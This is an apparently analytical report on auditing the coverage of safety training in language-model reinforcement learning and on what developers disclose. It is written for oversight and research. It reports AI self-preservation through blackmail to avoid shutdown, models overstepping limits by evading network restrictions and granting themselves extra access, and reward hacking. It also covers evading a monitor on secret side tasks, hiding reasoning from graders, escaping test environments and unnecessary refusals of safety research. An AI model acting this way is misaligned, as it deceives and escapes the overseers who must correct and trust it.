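A grader can also be correct but too coarse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They wrote similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge confirmed that the model had not taken the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model did even worse, which they attribute to that model being poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

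They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. The best version cut the rate to about 3%. These answers had to pass the same check as the earlier ones, but they explained more often why the unethical option was wrong. Under a pass-or-fail reward for avoiding that option, a group containing both kinds of answer would be silent because every answer would get the same reward, even though the difference mattered a great deal in supervised training. So a model can still have something to learn from answers that all get the same reward.

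**Retraining without the category.** If the developer removes a fully silent category from reinforcement learning only, safety should change no more than it does between ordinary runs. A larger change would suggest that something other than the safety verdict, such as a format reward or the KL penalty, was changing the model through those prompts. Removing the category from the supervised and preference data as well shows whether its prompts affected safety at an earlier stage. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar comparison, with and without a suspect training environment, as a standard step when Anthropic investigates a behaviour. The comparison takes several runs with the category and several without it, so it makes sense to do the tests in the table first.

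### Carry-over from other training

Training on other prompts can still change the model's behavior in a silent category, and Kutasov and colleagues give the most detailed evidence that this behavior can improve.

They considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model with habits from pre-training. They concluded that this gap in coverage was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety prompts were chats in which the model had no tools, whereas the test put the model in charge of tasks such as handling a company's email. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI wasn't named Claude, as if part of the safety training applied only to the character called Claude.

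Their most efficient remedy was training data that differed greatly from the test. In this "difficult advice" data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never has to choose an action itself. Three million tokens of it lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour to around 1%, about the same as 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the test. The result depended on the quality of the answers. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

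Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice scored best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

A third experiment is closer to the cells of a coverage report. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary harmful chat requests, left the user's words unchanged, and added longer system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the request. Reinforcement learning that included these versions improved behaviour in the dilemmas faster than training on the plain chats alone. They call the effect substantial in their summary but "small but significant" in the section on the experiment, and the second description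 is safer. The result still suggests that training in one setting can affect behaviour in another that has no prompts of its own.

For an auditor, the main limitation is that all of these results concern whole datasets. Most come from supervised fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none includes a count of silent groups. The improvements lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so it can't show whether they would last through training without safety prompts.

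In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another team at Anthropic seven months later, Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from experience rather than measurement, but the results on the dilemma data are an example of it. Both accounts can be true if carry-over depends on what the answers teach, but an auditor still can't assume carry-over for a given category.

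An auditor also can't predict carry-over from the list of prompts. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning, and therefore identical coverage reports for that stage, could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents described.

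Tests on new material can at least show how far a particular fix extends. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, one at a time, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that a fix can extend beyond the tests used to develop it. Whether a fix for deception also helps with jailbreaks is a separate question, which a developer needs to test directly before relying on one category to cover the other.

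### Reinforcement learning with no safety prompts

Silence is worrying partly because a model's behaviour can change even in areas where nobody trains it. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with and without safety prompts. Half of their models began GRPO as ordinary base models, straight from pre-training. The other half first went through an extra stage on about 200 million tokens, in which they learned to reason about a request's purpose, the relevant facts and the likely consequences, for harmful and ordinary requests alike.

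Each GRPO run used 5,000 prompts. In the mixed runs, half were safety prompts, and in the general-only runs there were no safety prompts and no safety rewards. For Qwen3-4B, the general-only run ended with a safety score 13.2 points below that of the mixed run when training started from the base model. With the extra stage, the difference was only 1.4 points. Usefulness hardly changed. (The safety score is 100% minus the share of harmful requests and attacks that succeed.)

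The differences that Zhao and colleagues call safety drops are between the final models from two training runs, rather than between one model before and after training. The base model became safer during mixed training, so some or all of the 13.2-point difference may be an improvement that the general-only run didn't produce. The difference alone doesn't show that general-only training made the model less safe.

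The starting point had a large effect. After mixed training, the model with the extra stage was 5.9 points safer than the one without it, so after general-only training the gap must have been about 17.7 points. A coverage report would show zero safety prompts for both general-only runs.

Their supervised experiments do allow a comparison with the starting models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over seven tests, when each model trained on answers with its own reasoning:

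| Model | Before fine-tuning | After general examples only | After half safety, half general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 30.4% | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 34.1% | 13.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 25.4% | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, extra stage | 8.4% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra stage | 6.6% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, extra stage | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

All three base models became safer without any safety examples. The general examples used the same style of reasoning, which includes thinking about consequences, and this may have carried over to harmful requests. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning instead, general examples made the smallest base model less safe, at 37.3%.

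The models with the extra stage started out safer, and all three became slightly less safe. Each percentage is based on at most 2,100 answers, so only the smallest model's rise of 2.8 points is clearly larger than the sampling error. Training without safety prompts can therefore improve safety, leave it roughly unchanged or reduce it, depending on the model and the data.

The stage at which a model sees the data matters too. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on one set of reasoning examples at two different stages. The attack success rate was 22.8% when they used the set for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, no better than with their standard fine-tuning data. It was 7.5% when they used the set in the extra stage before fine-tuning. Adding up a category's prompts across stages would treat these two uses as equal.

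### How far safe behaviour can erode

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of safe behaviour in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a range of learning rates and one or two passes through the data. The reward for safe behaviour fell as the models' KL divergence per token from their safety-trained versions increased, though larger models lost less. The mathematics problems did not teach the models to help with theft or self-harm, so the loss was a side effect.

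To make models more robust, Sabbaghi and colleagues maximise the lowest average reward that a model could have after moving a KL distance of at most ρ. The mathematics behind this also shows how much an all-safe record can hide. The worst possible change multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(−r/λ), where r is its reward and λ depends on ρ. With a pass-or-fail verdict, every safe answer becomes less likely by the same factor, and every unsafe one more likely by another. Only the total unsafe rate matters, and for a single prompt it can rise from u to at most q, where

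q · ln(q/u) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − u)) = ρ

For a KL distance of 0.1 over the whole answer, the limits are:

| Unsafe rate now (u) | Chance that a group of eight is all-safe | Highest unsafe rate after the change (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 92% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 17% |
| 20% | 17% | 40% |

An all-safe group is the most likely result in each of the first three rows, but the possible damage differs almost fivefold across them. For a 60-token answer, a distance of 0.1 is less than 0.002 per token, while most fine-tuning settings in the mathematics experiment moved the models by up to 0.3 per token. Ordinary training doesn't look for the most harmful change, so the table isn't a forecast. But Sabbaghi and colleagues limit the distance only on average over all prompts, so the model could move much further in one category than in the rest.

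One training method puts extra weight on low-scoring rollouts, and it substantially reduced the later loss of safety. It can't add this weight in a group where every rollout is safe, because none of them scores low.

### Learned behaviour or an unguarded area

The reassuring explanation for an all-safe category is that the model already behaves well. GRPO's updates then come from prompts where the answers still differ, and more updates on the silent prompts would waste compute. The worrying explanation is that nothing keeps the behaviour in place while thousands of updates on other prompts change the same parameters. Both can be true at different times, since a model may behave well at step 40 and have drifted by step 900.

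The meaning of silence depends largely on whether the silent prompts stay in the training mix. Suppose updates on other tasks push the unsafe rate on privacy requests from near zero to 2%. If the system still samples privacy prompts, 20 groups of eight answers have a 96% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer. Any group that contains one is mixed, so training starts to correct the drift. Sampling these prompts therefore served as monitoring even when it produced no updates. If a filter has removed them because they were too easy, the drift goes unnoticed and uncorrected.

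This protection covers only the kinds of requests that the prompts represent, and it works only if the grader detects unsafe answers. It does not help in an all-unsafe category, such as self-harm in the worked example, where the reassuring explanation never applied.

The general-only runs by Zhao and colleagues show what can happen when safety prompts are absent, but not what happens when they are present but silent. To separate the two explanations, a developer could start several runs from one checkpoint, keep the silent prompts in half of them, and replace them with general prompts in the other half. The developer would then test every run at regular steps on new requests from the category. If the unsafe rate stays level in both sets of runs, the model had learned the behaviour well enough to keep it through that amount of training. If the rate rises only in the runs without the silent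 prompts, those prompts were helping to maintain the behaviour. A rise in both sets would mean that the prompts don't represent the category well or that the grader misses failures.

The developer can use less compute by testing new requests on the checkpoints of a single run. This can reveal erosion but not whether the silent prompts would have prevented it. The developer needs about 390 answers at each checkpoint, preferably to 390 different requests, for a rise in the unsafe rate from 1% to 3% to equal two standard errors.

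## What do developers disclose now, and what could an outsider check?

To explain a silent category, an auditor has to regrade stored rollouts and test old checkpoints, which usually only the developer has. Outsiders depend on what developers publish, which is mostly about how finished models perform on tests.

### What recent documents contain

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes safety training in unusual detail, including the grading rule, the 5% weight in the reinforcement learning mixture and the ratio of harmful to harmless tasks. The prompts cover every harm category in Reflection's policy. They come from the company's own generator, vendors who collect human-written data, and the security company Gray Swan. Most are single requests, and the rest are longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools.

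A chart in the report shows the mix of these task types, but a task type isn't a harm category, since a jailbreak can be about weapons or privacy. Reflection's account of reinforcement learning doesn't give the number of prompts in each harm category or the number of tasks it dropped because the model already handled them. Readers can't work out these counts from the 5% weight either, because the report's figure of more than 100 million rollouts is for the large run for technical work, while the 5% applies to the separate safety and conversation model.

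The OpenAI paper by Yuan and colleagues doesn't give a category breakdown of the prompts used in safety training. Its table headed "Category distribution of safety-related prompts" lists 67.13% illicit behaviour, 13.65% hate, 9.81% sensitive information and 9.41% erotic content, but these figures appear to describe the test set. The table is in the appendix on experiments, and it matches the description of the test set as about 9,000 prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of which concern illicit behaviour. In the paper's controlled comparison, both models had the same amount of safety training, but the paper doesn't state that amount.

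OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in a few general sentences. The card for the earlier GPT-5.6 at least listed the broad sources of data, such as the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. The Astra card's tables by category contain only test results. OpenAI does disclose that half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model it had not used to generate training data.

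Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes the training data as a mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic described the training data for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in nearly the same words. The Mythos Preview card gives more detail about what the model did during training.

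| Document | What it discloses about safety training | Training prompts by risk category | Signal by risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Weight, harmful-to-harmless ratio, grading rule, task types | Not given for reinforcement learning | Not given |
| Yuan and colleagues | Stages and reward formula | Given only for test prompts | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | General description, use of held-out attackers | Not given | Not given |
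| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Rates of some unwanted behaviours per training episode | Not given | Not given |
| Ai2's preference data for OLMo 3 | The pairs themselves | Anyone can count them | Anyone can calculate some of it |

The last row is possible because Ai2 released the preference pairs and the model from before preference training. A researcher can use them to label the pairs by risk category and calculate each pair's gradient at the start of training. Reinforcement learning is harder to reconstruct. Even with the prompts, the grader and several checkpoints, an outsider could only sample new rollouts and estimate how often a group of rollouts would have given no training signal.

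### An error in 8% of training episodes

In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a training error. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task), the code that calculates the reward could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide what it is thinking.

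The error affected graphical computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, while earlier models almost never did. Anthropic doesn't attribute the rise to the error, and a more capable model might have improved anyway.

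The 8% figure measures how often the reasoning was available when rewards were assigned. It doesn't show how often the reasoning changed a reward and so affected the training signal. Code that only compares a finished spreadsheet with the right answer would give the same reward with or without access to the reasoning. But Anthropic notes that preference models also had access to the reasoning in some cases, and their scores could have depended on it.

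Suppose eight rollouts on an office task all produce the same correct spreadsheet, but in three of them the model writes in its reasoning that it will skip a check. A preference model that scores only the spreadsheet gives all eight a 1, so under GRPO each rollout gets an advantage of zero. If the preference model also scores the reasoning, it might give those three 0.8. They would then get an advantage of −1.29, and the other five would get +0.77. The update would come entirely from the difference in reasoning, and it could teach the model to skip the check without writing that it will.

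A developer could measure how much the reasoning affects rewards by regrading stored rollouts with the reasoning removed and counting how many rewards change. The record would need to include exactly what the grader received, which is easy to forget because developers assume they already know it.

A spot check could have found the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the person checking looks at the grader's input and knows that the reasoning shouldn't be there. If an error affected only one episode in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so software would have to do the checking.

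Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's training environments. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that the model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary.

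OpenAI has had similar accidents. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reports no clear loss in its ability to monitor the affected models' reasoning, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accidents would otherwise have caused. That figure is one reviewer's judgement, but the review shows that outsiders can assess a developer's evidence when the developer publishes enough of it.

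### What Anthropic found in its training transcripts

According to its system card, Anthropic also looked at how Mythos Preview behaved during training. An earlier Claude model summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process and rated how concerning each summary was. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In about 0.05% of episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. In about 0.2%, it gave itself more access to the computer it was working on than the task allowed.

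These rates show that a developer can report on training episode by episode, but not what the model learned from those episodes. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight downloads the answer and passes while the other seven fail. Under GRPO, the cheating rollout has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. If the grader catches the cheating and all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Both cases add one episode to the 0.01%, so the rates would be much more informative if developers reported the rewards with them.

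Anthropic tested a key part of this kind of monitoring on known examples of cheating. The monitoring detected about 90% of them often enough that they would be treated as a severe issue if they appeared in training. One example it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. This is a serious gap for an audit of safety prompts because a grader's error can also make harmful behaviour look like a success in the reward log.

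In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It linked the habit to training environments whose prompts mentioned one, went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, and changed the environments before continuing the run.

The company later tested cause and effect more directly. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then compared it with the same model before this training. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the original model did not misbehave to the same degree. Because this training concentrated on flawed environments, a few of them among thousands of sound ones could have a much smaller effect.

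### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a completed example, covers the kinds of data, their approximate amounts and their sources, including web crawlers, user data and synthetic data. It mentions safety training only in a list of purposes for which OpenAI may generate synthetic examples. The template has no field for reinforcement learning prompts, risk categories or what the model learned from any of the data.

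The amounts are too coarse to reveal changes in safety training. For text, the highest option is "More than 10 trillion tokens". A set of 10,000 safety prompts with 500 tokens each would be 0.00005% of 10 trillion, so OpenAI could double the set or delete it without changing the amount it reports. OpenAI also applies the same disclosures to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, even though safety training may change between releases.

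The Act separately requires technical documentation, which regulators can request but the public doesn't see. It must describe the training methods, what the model is designed to optimise, and the number and main characteristics of the data points. For the most capable models, it must also cover alignment and fine-tuning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, includes a form for much of this information. A regulator could reasonably read these duties as covering the number of reinforcement learning prompts, but the duties don't require a record of rewards or of each prompt's effect.

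California's AB 2013 may come closest to requiring developers to disclose risk categories. It requires them to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train their generative AI systems, including the approximate number of data points and, for labelled data, the types of labels. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so developers could have to list risk labels, but it doesn't require a count for each label.

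California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with safety plans and serious incidents, and neither requires a breakdown of training prompts. SB 53 defines critical incidents to include events such as the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control that injures someone. That definition probably wouldn't have covered the exposure of reasoning to the reward code, so Anthropic's account of that error went beyond what the law clearly required.

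### What different kinds of access allow

How much outsiders can verify depends on what the developer gives them:

| Access | What they can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the finished model | How it answers new requests in each category | Which prompts or stages produced the behaviour |
| The model's parameters | The same, plus rare answers and gradients for prompts of their own | Which prompts the developer used |
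| Parameters, checkpoints and a fixed training dataset | Counts by category, and the effect of removing examples and retraining | The original rollouts from reinforcement learning |
| The developer's training logs | Rewards, silent groups, discarded prompts and the grader's input | Anything the developer didn't record |

Beam belongs in the second row. Outsiders can test it on privacy or self-harm requests, but they can't tell from its behaviour which changes came from safety prompts in reinforcement learning, because of the later distillation.

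An outside group can work with a developer without getting the access in the last row. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to test how well GPT-6 Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, which requires only use of the model. In August 2026, Anthropic announced plans for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to independently review incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic didn't say whether the review would include training logs. An outside assessor can examine the signal from safety prompts only if the developer has recorded it and agrees to share it.

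An assessor with the logs could check a random sample of them. If 300 randomly chosen groups all have correct rewards, labels and grader inputs, the assessor can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all groups are faulty. But a sample of that size from the earlier worked example would include only about three of the 100 self-harm groups, so the assessor should sample each category separately and check every group in the small categories.

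The assessor also needs to know that the log is complete. A developer could send the assessor a hash of each day's log during training, so that the assessor could detect any later change. The number of groups in the log should match the number the system generated, allowing for some technical failures. In Beam's training system, for example, completed rollouts can disappear when the machines that generated them fail, and interrupted ones restart from the original prompt. A few missing entries would be normal, but the developer would need to explain a gap concentrated in one risk category.

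### Whether developers should publish more

The strongest reason to publish coverage by category is that developers blame some failures on gaps in coverage. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves extra permissions or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic believes a lack of coverage was an important cause, and it added environments that penalise such behaviour. Anthropic also traced unnecessary refusals of AI safety research requests to an imbalance between existing datasets, and fixed them by rebalancing the data, without training on any safety research requests. Published counts could help outsiders ask about such gaps before a model is widely used.

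Prompt counts alone wouldn't predict how a model behaves after training, however. Reflection enlarged the model it was training for safety and conversation from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters but kept the same data and recipe, so a table of prompts by category would have been identical for both models. With the larger model, unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the share of harmful requests handled correctly also fell, by 3.1%.

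**Confidentiality.** Developers don't want to reveal training recipes that competitors could copy. Anthropic's risk report has several redactions to protect intellectual property, including one attached to its statement that the reasoning error affected earlier models. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish prompts and rollouts, but a weaker reason to withhold the percentage of groups in each category that were mixed, all-safe or all-unsafe, because these figures reveal little about how to build a model. Reflection has already published details that other companies might consider sensitive, such as the weight of safety tasks.

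Reporting that every self-harm group was unsafe could show attackers a model's weak spots. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the details to assessors first and publishing them after fixing the problem. OpenAI already publishes test results by category, which are at least as useful to an attacker. Publishing the text of tests is riskier than publishing a table of percentages, because the text could end up in the training data of future models, which might then recognise the tests. Anthropic keeps many of its audit scenarios private for this reason.

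**Developers can improve some numbers without improving safety.** If a regulator required half of all safety groups to be mixed, a developer could meet the target by using a worse grader. If the model answered a prompt safely every time but the grader got 5% of its verdicts wrong at random, about 34% of groups of eight would look mixed, and each of them would train the model on an error. Raising the sampling temperature or choosing only prompts of medium difficulty would also increase the share of mixed groups.

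This is the most serious of the three objections, and it is a reason not to use the mixed share as a target. Anthropic handles a similar problem by keeping its audits and training monitors separate from the data it uses to develop fixes. Regulators could treat coverage figures in a similar way. They could require developers to report the figures and let assessors choose which categories to investigate, without rewarding any particular figure.
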